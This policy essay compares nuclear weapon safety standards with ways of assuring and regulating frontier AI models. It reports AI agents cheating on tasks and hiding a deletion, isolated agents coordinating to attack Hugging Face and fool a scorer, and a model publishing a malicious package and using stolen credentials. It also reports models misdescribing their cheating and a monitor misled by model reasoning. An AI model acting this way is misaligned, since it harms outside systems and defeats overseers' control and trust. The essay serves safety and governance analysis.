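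Testing can demonstrate such low failure rates in exceptional cases. Butler and Finelli calculate that it could demonstrate the flight requirement in a little over a year for a system that receives one input a day, if testers can check ten inputs a second. Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) shows that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

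Regulators have dealt with the problem in different ways. The certification guidance for civil airliners that Littlewood and Strigini quote sets no numerical limit for software errors, because the available estimates were considered unreliable. It asks for good development practice instead, but Littlewood and Strigini thought this gave far less assurance than needed. British nuclear guidance of the early 1990s did not let analysts assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. The Army's fuze reviewers give software no credit and assume a failure probability near 100 percent.

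### What fills the gap for fuzes and warheads

A mechanical lock has an advantage over software because engineers can test it under loads far beyond anything it will meet. Suppose a design's locks release on average at 1,000 times the force of gravity, with a standard deviation of 50, and the worst drop in handling produces 700. That is six standard deviations below the average, so if the release loads follow a bell curve, only about one lock in a billion would release in such a drop. Testing fifty locks is enough to estimate the average and spread fairly well, so a small test can support a claim of a very low failure rate.

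This works because a lock responds smoothly to force. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software failures come from particular combinations of events, and testers usually have no single stress to increase. Even for the lock, the result assumes that the bell curve holds far beyond the range of the 50 measurements. It would not have covered the latch in Fowler's example, which a technician had hardened by mistake.

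Fault trees reduce the testing further. Demonstrating a failure rate of one in 1,000 for each of two safety features takes about 3,000 failure-free trials per feature, or 6,000 in all. Demonstrating the combined rate of one in a million by testing the pair together would take about 3 million. The saving depends entirely on the assumption that the two features fail independently.

Test results also stay valid only while the design stays the same, which is one reason an Army fuze certificate covers a single configuration. Littlewood and Strigini recommend changing trusted designs in small steps, so that most of the old evidence still applies. They warn that a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, and that only another long run without failure can give confidence in the repair.

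The military keeps testing samples of its weapons after they enter service. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) describes a June 2020 instruction from US Strategic Command, which plans the use of nuclear weapons. The instruction requires the services to run enough tests each year to detect a decline of a set size in reliability or accuracy from the year before. Over the long term, the test weapons should be a random sample of the deployed force. A service that cannot run the required number of tests must request a waiver and estimate the risk. The government has withheld the exact thresholds.

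These tests measure whether the weapon works when someone orders its use. If a service flew ten test weapons in a year and all of them worked, that would rule out only failure rates above 26 percent. Inspecting the samples can also reveal aging or defective safety parts, but no flight program measures the chance of an accidental detonation.

### Where the evidence is weakest

Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested the assumption of independence. Programmers wrote 27 versions of one program, and the experimenters ran all of them on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on about seven inputs in 10,000, but versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everybody.

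That experiment worked because the programs were not very reliable. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, two of them would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably still show no joint failure, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. Tests cannot establish independence at the failure rates that matter for safety, though they can refute it.

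Fuzes have the same difficulty. In the earlier example, a shared cause defeated both locks in only one fuze in 100,000. Testing a qualification batch would almost certainly not reveal it, so engineers have to anticipate such causes.

Analysts also have to identify the accidents that could happen. The simulations that worried the Drell panel in 1990 raised the estimated risk of some warheads even though the warheads had not changed.

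A very low estimate also has to allow for the chance that the analysis behind it is wrong. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue that such doubt can rarely be avoided and that expert judgment will remain part of such analyses. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the safety analysis of a warhead contains a serious mistake, and that a warhead with that flaw would detonate once in 100,000 lifetimes. The possibility of a mistake then adds a risk of one in 100 million, which is ten times the limit. To keep this risk within the limit, the reviewers would have to be 99.99 percent sure that the analysis contained no such mistake.

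The claim that all American warheads meet the limits therefore rests on an engineering argument rather than an observed failure rate. The argument is still quite credible because it involves few parts and familiar physics, and rival laboratories and agencies can check it.

### Why the method does not carry over to AI

Johnson and Butler write in *Design for Validation* that reliability analysis stays manageable only if the reliability model includes few interacting parts and their failures interact simply. Safety devices in fuzes and warheads can meet that condition. A frontier AI model has an enormous number of numerical settings, adjusted automatically in training, and its developers only partly understand how those settings produce its behavior.

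A general-purpose model also lacks a full specification. By contrast, a fuze must not arm before launch, and engineers can check each part of the design against that rule. Bloomfield and Rushby note that developers of general-purpose models often don't know what applications people will build, what other components will surround the model or where it will operate. Without that knowledge, developers can't carry out a proper hazard analysis, so they fall back on random testing, robustness checks and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior. Bloomfield and Rushby think these methods give "very low confidence."

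A mathematical proof would avoid the need for so many tests, because a proved property holds for every input the proof covers. But a proof requires an exact statement of what must never happen, and "the model must not help cause a disaster" is not exact enough. Littlewood and Strigini add that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

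A chatbot's operating environment is also open-ended. DoD can describe the conditions a warhead will meet between the stockpile and the target, but millions of people can give a chatbot any task they like. According to Littlewood and Strigini, a program's failure rate applies only to the environment where it was measured, and when they wrote there was no method for converting it to another.

Some of those people will be trying to make the model fail. Lightning strikes a warhead at random, but an attacker can search for the one input in a billion that works. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes attempts to bypass models' safeguards and get help with chemical weapons. A single attempt succeeds 1.4 percent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts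 were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 tries against the first model and 12 against the second. Real attackers learn from their failures, which raises their odds, but a developer who notices the attempts can block them. An attacker who gets past a safeguard is still far from having a weapon.

Finally, developers replace their models every few months. In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, the new model carried out unauthorized attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The testers had turned off the filters that normally block such activity. A good record for the older models would have been a poor guide to the new one, just as a certificate for one fuze would be a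 poor guide to a different fuze.

It is easier to run many trials on an AI model than on a fuze. A developer can run 3 million simulated tasks without destroying anything, and Gray Swan's tracker draws on 8.5 million red-teaming conversations. The quality of the trials is therefore a bigger obstacle than their number. The 3/n rule applies only if the trials resemble real use and the model behaves the same whether or not it can tell it is being tested.

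The rule also assumes that testers recognize every failure. If an automated monitor catches only half of the failures, testers need twice as many trials. If it also wrongly flags one clean run in 1,000, then 3 million runs will produce about 3,000 false alarms that someone has to check.

More of the same testing would not solve these problems. Bloomfield and Rushby write that for critical systems it is "not sufficient to just try harder."

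### Safety cases for AI

A different method might be the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers write one before major decisions, such as releasing a model, and that independent reviewers examine it. In its sample safety case, the developer has to show that the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is below one in 10 million.

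The sample's argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause such an event. This is a sensible way around the testing problem, because a model that cannot help anyone build a weapon will not do so however many people ask. But the evidence is capability tests, expert consultation, red-teaming reports and forecasts of later improvements. None of these yields a probability, so any claim of one in 10 million would depend on judgment. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the methods are at an early stage and that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous systems.

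In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a critique from the University of York, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but not much of the practice. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and keep it up to date until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues find that AI safety cases mostly justify releasing a finished model because tests found nothing wrong. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and that testing is only one step. They want AI safety cases to cover the choice of training data and methods, the decision to try a new architecture, and monitoring after release.

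Nobody seems to have published a direct reply, but the 2024 paper contains part of one. Buhl and colleagues note that in some fields developers write the case before building the system and update it throughout the system's life. They also say a case could inform the decision to begin training, although their main example is deployment. On that point the two sides differ mainly in emphasis.

The York proposal resembles the military's process for fuzes, in which reviewers see the concept early and return at several stages. It would probably catch hazards that a test before release would miss. But it does not make very low failure rates easier to demonstrate, because a record of careful decisions is strong evidence only if someone knows which decisions make a model safe. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many quantitative methods to work poorly on general-purpose models.

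Others doubt that companies will write strong cases in time. An Effective Altruism Forum essay, *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases*, puts the chance of success below 20 percent if companies build AI that outperforms top human experts within four years.

### What testers can measure now

Gray Swan also measures how often AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026, scores for 20 models ranged from 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0 percent.

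Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary to finish a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

The lowest rate, one run in 125, is 8,000 times the limit for a fuze. This ratio doesn't measure relative danger, because cheating on a task is a different failure from causing a catastrophe, and a run is a different unit from a fuze's life. The comparison shows only that testers can now measure failure rates down to about one in a few hundred runs. Faisal reports five repeats of each variant, so each model had at least 125 runs. A model that never cheated in 125 runs could still have a true rate of up to 2.4 percent.

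Cheating may still be a sign of worse failures, as the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) suggests. But nobody has a reliable way to convert a cheating rate into a probability of disaster.

Even the count of cheating is uncertain. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports on hacking exercises with rules about which systems a model may attack. Every model tested tried to cheat some of the time, and the rate did not consistently rise or fall with capability. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases. When testers asked the models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. A developer therefore can't count failures by asking the model, whereas a fuze that arms in a test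 leaves physical evidence.

### A simple safeguard around an unproven component

If engineers can't demonstrate that a component is safe, they can sometimes put a simple safeguard around it and demonstrate that the safeguard works. Littlewood and Strigini recommend isolating safety functions in separate, simple subsystems, and Bloomfield and Rushby call such a device a guard. In a nuclear reactor, a protection system doesn't need a detailed model of the core. It can monitor a few values such as temperature, pressure and flow, and shut the reactor down if any leaves its safe range. A warhead's strong links also work regardless of what the rest of its electronics does.

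Suppose an AI system attempts a forbidden action once in 100 uses, and the guard misses one forbidden action in 10,000. If the two failures are independent, one forbidden action gets through per million uses on average. Testers can demonstrate the guard's rate with about 30,000 trials in which it misses nothing. An engineer who gave the AI no credit, as the Army's reviewers do with fuze software, would claim a failure rate of only one in 10,000 for the whole system, but would not need to measure the AI to support that claim.

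Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using guards where checking a result is easier than producing it. A limit on a machine's speed, a cap on payments or a lock that needs a person's key is easy to check. A rule against harmful advice is much harder to check, because the guard would need to understand the advice about as well as the model does. A second AI model could do the checking, but testers would have to establish its failure rate too. If it had similar training, it might also make the same mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby found that company safety frameworks mostly relied on adjusting the model itself, which they compare to "the fox guarding the henhouse."

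A guard for an AI system is also hard to test because, unlike a failing fuze part, a model may look for a way around it. One of AISI's hacking exercises was impossible to solve because of a setup error. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service in an attempt to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems. Trials against random faults would give little idea of how a guard performs against such a model, so the 30,000 trials would have to include determined attempts to get past it.

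## Which tier should frontier AI fall into?

Consequence, volume, cost and politics explain much of how strict the weapons rules are, and all four apply to AI. Consequence and volume favor a strict tier for the most capable models. Cost favors a looser one, though less strongly than it does for munitions, and political demand for strict rules is growing.

### Consequence: break-ins during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which AI agents had to break into target programs and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The nonprofit evaluator METR and the research group Redwood Research later examined what the agents did. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages through a shared software repository.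 About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Flaws in the test had made many agents' tasks impossible. The attackers seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and they took part even though they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was not aware its agents were hacking Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, most of the activity came from an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. A rule that applies only when a company releases a model would not have covered the prototype.

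In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model's behavior barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic admits that its checks before release did not reveal misbehavior this severe.

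None of these reports describes a death. The developers had also assigned hacking tasks and, in Anthropic's case, switched off the safeguards included in customers' versions. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use. Still, an investigator of the Hugging Face attack, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot." The agents' narrow aim probably limited the damage more than any safeguard did.

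A death toll on the scale of a warhead accident would more likely come from a biological weapon that a model had helped someone build. Anthropic has two risk thresholds for this danger, a lower one for known types of chemical and biological weapon and a higher one for novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one.

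There is little experimental evidence on this danger. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. AI help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about those of late 2026.

DoD's general method would put a model that could help with such an attack in the Catastrophic row, no matter how few of its users intend one.

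### Volume: a billion uses a day

Suppose people and programs use a model a billion times a day. If one use in a million produces a fault, that is a thousand faults a day, or 365,000 a year. Even a rate of one in a billion, the figure for warheads, would produce an average of one fault a day. For faults to average less than one a year, the rate would have to be below one in 365 billion.

Most faults do little harm, such as putting the wrong date in a letter. But if one in 10,000 of the thousand daily faults killed someone, they would cause about 36 deaths a year. Under the earlier assumptions, a million fuzes failing at the highest rate allowed would cause ten deaths over their whole service lives.

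Copies of a model also share their weaknesses. Fuzes from one production line differ slightly, and most of their failures are separate events. Every copy of an AI model has the same parameters, so a prompt that gets around one copy's training will probably work on the others. This is a common-cause failure on a scale that fuze designers rarely face. Developers can correct every copy they host at once, which an army can't do with its fuzes, but they can't correct a copy that somebody has already downloaded.

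Choosing the unit is as hard here as it was for the Patriot. Anthropic found its first three incidents in a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Those incidents involved six runs, or about one in 24,000, which is 42 times the fuze limit. The company then searched 481 million records of many kinds, including training runs, and found seven that involved break-ins of this severity, or one in 69 million, which is far below the fuze limit. The second figure looks better than it should because it includes many runs in which the model had no opportunity to attack anyone.

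Legal definitions also matter to the choice of tier. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, laws in California and New York count deaths toward a "catastrophic risk" only if they arise from a single incident, so deaths from separate incidents can't be added together. A federal draft from earlier in 2026, the Great American AI Act, left that condition out.

### Cost: delay and lost benefits

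Manufacturers have to put a second lock in every fuze, but one review of an AI model covers all of its copies. Reviews are also cheap for a company that spends billions. For example, METR's team of three spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in free computing credits. Monitoring costs more because a monitor has to run whenever the model does.

The larger drawback is delay. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 created a voluntary review process for advanced models. The government may ask participating developers for up to 30 days' access to a model before its first release to selected partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

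Suppose a new model would be worth $10 billion a year more to its users than the one it replaces. A 30-day delay then costs about $820 million, which equals 82 lives at the earlier value of $10 million each. The delay is worthwhile if the review lowers the chance of an accident that kills a million people by at least one in 12,000. For a year's delay, the review would have to lower it by at least one in 1,000. If the model would also save 1,000 lives a year, perhaps through better medical advice, both delays cost twice as much.

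These requirements are modest if the chance of disaster is close to what some researchers fear, but impossible to meet if it is already below one in a million. The result also depends on whether reviewers would find the problem, which Anthropic's own tests missed.

Delaying a release can also keep a worse model in use. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of its incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Holding back Mythos 5.1 for a month would have left its users with Mythos 5 for that month. The nuclear stockpile had a similar problem in 1990, when it still held old warheads that lacked modern electrical safety and had yet to be replaced.

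### Politics: attention after Mythos

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in the debate after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities. Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) notes that by December the newsletter Transformer had published a poll that found voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown.

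Congress has moved more slowly. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

AI has most of the features that Slovic linked to dread, such as the potential to kill many people at once, so it will probably get more public attention than its death toll alone would justify, as nuclear power did. The weapons record suggests that accidents can turn this attention into rules. The Thule crash, for example, probably sped up limits that engineers were already working on. A serious AI accident could do the same for whichever bill is closest to ready, so the content of the drafts matters even while none of them can pass.

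### Approval before release

People who want a nuclear-grade standard for the most capable models argue that an accident could do permanent damage on a huge scale, leaving nobody able to learn from the first one. They therefore want proof of safety beforehand, and not only from the company that wants to sell the product. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, told the Guardian in May 2025 that companies should calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligent system before building it. He calls this probability the Compton constant, after the physicist who reportedly set a risk limit of three in a million for the first atomic test.

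Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, has introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff argues that Congress let social media companies regulate themselves, that this failed, and that it must not happen again. Licensing used to have support inside the industry. OpenAI openly advocated it early in the debate, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

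Nuclear surety is an awkward fit for frontier AI. It covers about 3,700 warheads that the government owns, guards and seldom alters. Companies sell access to AI models to almost anyone, copy the models at little cost and replace them every few months. DoD can leave five years between safety studies of a warhead system, but few AI models stay in use that long.

The comparison with nuclear weapons works better for model designs than for individual copies. A nuclear safety group studies a type of weapon rather than each warhead, and there are few frontier models and few companies that make them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that government assessments could be faster and more independent than those by a new private industry. It also warns that a review requirement is effective only if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation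 (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, has the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

Approval at release would also come late. A nuclear safety group meets before full-scale engineering begins, and the Department of Energy's rules cover the workshop as well as the finished warhead. A license that applied only at release would not have covered OpenAI's prototype.

### Tiers that rise with capability

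Under company safety frameworks, a developer lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and sets a threshold for each. If tests show a model has crossed one, the company adds safeguards before going further. CSIS sees an emerging consensus that developers should write and publish such frameworks. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) follows the same approach. Companies that sign it define risk tiers by what a model can do, include at least one tier the model has not reached, and leave a safety margin.

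Supporters can point out that most models could not cause a catastrophe, so holding all of them to a nuclear-grade standard would waste money and delay useful products. Writing the thresholds in advance also forces a company to decide what it would do before it has a valuable model ready to release. Buhl and colleagues want developers to also justify the thresholds by explaining why a model below them is safe enough.

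The weapons rules suggest a gap in this approach. A model's capability is like a warhead's yield, which determines how bad a failure would be, not how likely it is. Designers use strong and weak links to prevent accidental detonation, and measuring the yield would not show whether these links work. In the 2026 incidents, the models' hacking ability was already known, but their developers were surprised that the models hacked the wrong targets.

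The other problem is that, in most company frameworks, the same company sets the threshold, runs the tests and judges the result. The military services now have much the same control over insensitive munitions, and the long history of waivers for those munitions suggests that inconvenient standards tend to be relaxed. The cluster munitions rule also shows that a threshold set years ahead may be abandoned when it becomes hard to meet.

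A related idea is to grade by the size of the developer, as the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act would have done, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and one of its sponsors, said the aim was to concentrate on the handful of companies that build the most advanced models. Size is a fair stand-in for capability as long as only rich companies can train such models. Under munitions rules, however, a small manufacturer's fuze must meet the same one-in-a-million limit as a large one's.

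### The same model in an office and in a weapon

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who has founded several AI companies, argued for grading by use when he opposed a California AI safety bill in 2024. An electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and Ng thinks lawmakers should regulate those products rather than the motor. On this view, the same model needs little assurance for drafting office emails and a great deal for picking a drone's targets.

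Safety engineers have reason to agree, because a hazard analysis has to start from a known use. Feakins and colleagues count frontier AI as safety-critical only in some settings. The military already works this way when it certifies a fuze for a single application or sends an autonomous weapon back for senior review when its targets change.

Grading by use works well for accidents but badly for misuse. Fuze rules assume that the device has no goals of its own and that nobody handling it wants it to fail. Someone with an ordinary office subscription can ask a model for help with a cyberattack, and that person then determines the use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested inside the developer's own systems, which would count as a low-risk use under any classification.

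Grading by use cannot cover dangers that exist however a model is used. The European Union's AI Act therefore combines strict duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, with separate duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. DoD also grades both the object and its use, since a warhead has its own numerical limits and each weapon system that carries it needs safety rules too.

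### AI as ordinary technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did. They expect organizations to adopt it most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, which gives regulators, insurers and courts time to respond. They favor building resilience, meaning stronger defenses against whatever harm occurs, and oppose restricting advanced models to a few licensed companies, because that would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

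MIL-STD-882E is the military's version of ordinary regulation. It covers trucks and rifles, and it sets no maximum level of risk. It works because truck mishaps, like most fuze accidents, are small enough to learn from.

AI developers have learned from the 2026 incidents too. Anthropic added tests aimed at the behavior it had missed, and its newer models did better in the replication, which is evidence for this position. But the argument about slow adoption does not apply to these incidents, because they took place inside laboratories and their testing partners before customers had adopted anything. The agents in the OpenAI test also moved too quickly for courts or insurers to act. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had a general way to forge the proof that their tasks required, and the attack on Hugging Face began within about three days.

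Ordinary law also needs someone to be liable. The Institute for Security and Technology says liability for severe harms is the hardest part of a proposed scheme to define, and thinks the other obligations would have few consequences without it.

### Which parts of the nuclear tier could apply now?

Nuclear surety combines several requirements, and most of them do not depend on a demonstrated failure rate.

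| Part of nuclear surety | Could it apply to frontier AI now? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who do not answer to the designers | Yes | Companies still set the scope of most reviews |
| Two independent safeguards against each credible accident | Yes, for actions that engineers can define | Safeguards that share a weakness |
| Protection against misuse and theft | Mostly | The public uses the models, and nobody can recall a downloaded copy |
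| A named official who accepts the remaining risk | Yes | None that is technical |
| A demonstrated limit of one in a billion | No | No known method of demonstrating it |

Independent review has made the most progress. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff members would have access much like its own employees', and that Anthropic could require narrow redactions in their reports but not veto them. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that let it redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

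The Hugging Face investigation fell far short of a nuclear safety group's review. OpenAI defined what the investigators could examine. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists the questions the investigation left out, including those a nuclear safety group would ask first, such as whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intruders got and whether the planned fixes were adequate. METR took no payment and stands by its conclusions, but says it was aware during editing that a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. Because there were more than a thousand very long records, METR also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable.

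Two rules from the nuclear study groups would help and require little to adopt. Nobody may change the substance of a signed report, and the recipient must answer every recommendation with reasons. According to The Decoder, METR has called for companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the causes of the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

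The rule of two independent safeguards would have applied directly to Anthropic's incidents. The models ran without the usual filters, so only network isolation separated them from the real internet. One configuration error removed that isolation, which a fuze board would call a single-point failure. In OpenAI's case, the agents reached each other through a single shared package repository.

A second safeguard is hard to add because it has to be independent of the first. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness missed the Mythos 5 case because it relied on the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. The Patriot crew of 2003 made a similar mistake when it accepted the software's label. A monitor that blocks dangerous actions as they happen caught the behavior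 reliably. Developers could therefore count network isolation and a live blocking monitor as two measures, but should not count a monitor that depends on the model's own account.

A stolen model works for a thief just as a stolen shell does, but developers can guard against theft mostly with security measures that other industries already use. They could apply the two-person rule, and the screening that goes with it, to anyone who handles the files that contain a model. A company that runs the model on its own computers also has something like a permissive action link, since it can cut off a customer at any time. But nuclear surety works partly because only vetted people ever touch the weapon, and no company can vet hundreds of millions of customers.

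Requiring a named official to accept the remaining risk is the easiest part to adopt. For every model it trains or releases, a company could record the known hazards, the evidence and the official who accepted the risk. The record would show who knew what, which was unclear while OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face.

A numerical limit for frontier AI can be chosen, but developers cannot demonstrate that a model meets it, because testers can now measure failure rates only down to about one in a few hundred runs. Buhl and colleagues use a sample limit of one in 10 million a year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people, which is close to the one in eight million a year that the warhead limit allows the whole stockpile in normal conditions. At a billion uses a day, the sample limit would permit one such event in about 3.7 billion billion uses, and no test could come close to confirming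 that. Developers could still demonstrate modest limits for simple guards around a model.

### What governs frontier AI in December 2026

| Arrangement | What it asks for | Status | Closest weapons rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | Thresholds and safeguards that the company chooses | Mostly voluntary | Insensitive munitions, where each service sets requirements and grants its own exceptions |
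| White House accord | Safety team, internal controls, outside auditor, board review | Voluntary | The general method, with senior acceptance and no maximum risk |
| Executive Order 14409 | Government access before release for models above a classified cyber threshold | Voluntary | Senior review of autonomous weapons |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Transparency, safety frameworks, incident reports | Enacted | Hazard tracking under the general method |
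| EU code of practice | Capability tiers, safety margins, outside evaluation | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Insensitive munitions, with an outside check |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verifiers, and power to block dangerous models | Proposed | Senior review of autonomous weapons |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Proposed | Nuclear safety rules, which officials must approve before a service takes custody |
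| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards, power to block | Discussion draft | Nuclear surety without the numerical limits |

Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the accord on September 29. Trump called it "morally binding," according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), and the text allows that it may later make sense to turn its steps into law. In early December the companies agreed that each would form a safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that no date is set for the auditors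 to finish. The companies also write the standards that the auditors will check.

The executive order gives the government more of the judgment, but the criterion is classified. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standards and decides which models meet them. The Federation of American Scientists criticizes this combination because outsiders can't catch errors, and proposes that federally funded research centers do the assessments while the agencies keep the final decision. In the nuclear system, the Department of Energy can object to DoD's judgment, and a joint council settles the dispute.

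*'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House has said it will not publish the framework. In September, a coalition letter on the advocacy group ARI's website (2026) asked Trump to release it. Nuclear rules also keep some details secret, including the weak points of use control, but anyone can read the surety standards and the numerical limits. The government can reasonably keep secret a test that an attacker could exploit, but it is harder to defend hiding who must take the test and what happens if they fail.

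The states have gone further toward binding rules. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Like MIL-STD-882E, these laws rely more on records than on a maximum level of risk.

The three main proposals in Congress would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues, who compared them on December 4, describe the FRONTIER Act as the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. Its backers see that as a strength. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of Fathom, argued in a statement on Capitol Releases for a competitive market of independent verifiers because the technology changes faster than any law. The military's fuze boards support this only in part. They show that expert reviewers can work with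 general design principles, but they also hold designers to a fixed limit, and designers do not choose their reviewers. A market of verifiers would need a rule to stop companies from choosing the most lenient one.

The MONITOR Act would require approval before release and would also rely on independent organizations for testing. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. It therefore has the strength of the nuclear custody rules, but its weakness is that it would apply at release.

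The SAFE AI Act comes closest to nuclear surety. Government evaluators would work inside companies and test models before the companies used them internally, so the Act could have covered OpenAI's prototype. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that harm third parties. CAISI could also require companies to keep capability growth within set limits and maintain meaningful human oversight. Nuclear surety has no such limit on growth because warheads do not help design new warheads.

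The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three with a Republican backer, Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the act became law, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. A developer that released a new model every three months would release six in that time.
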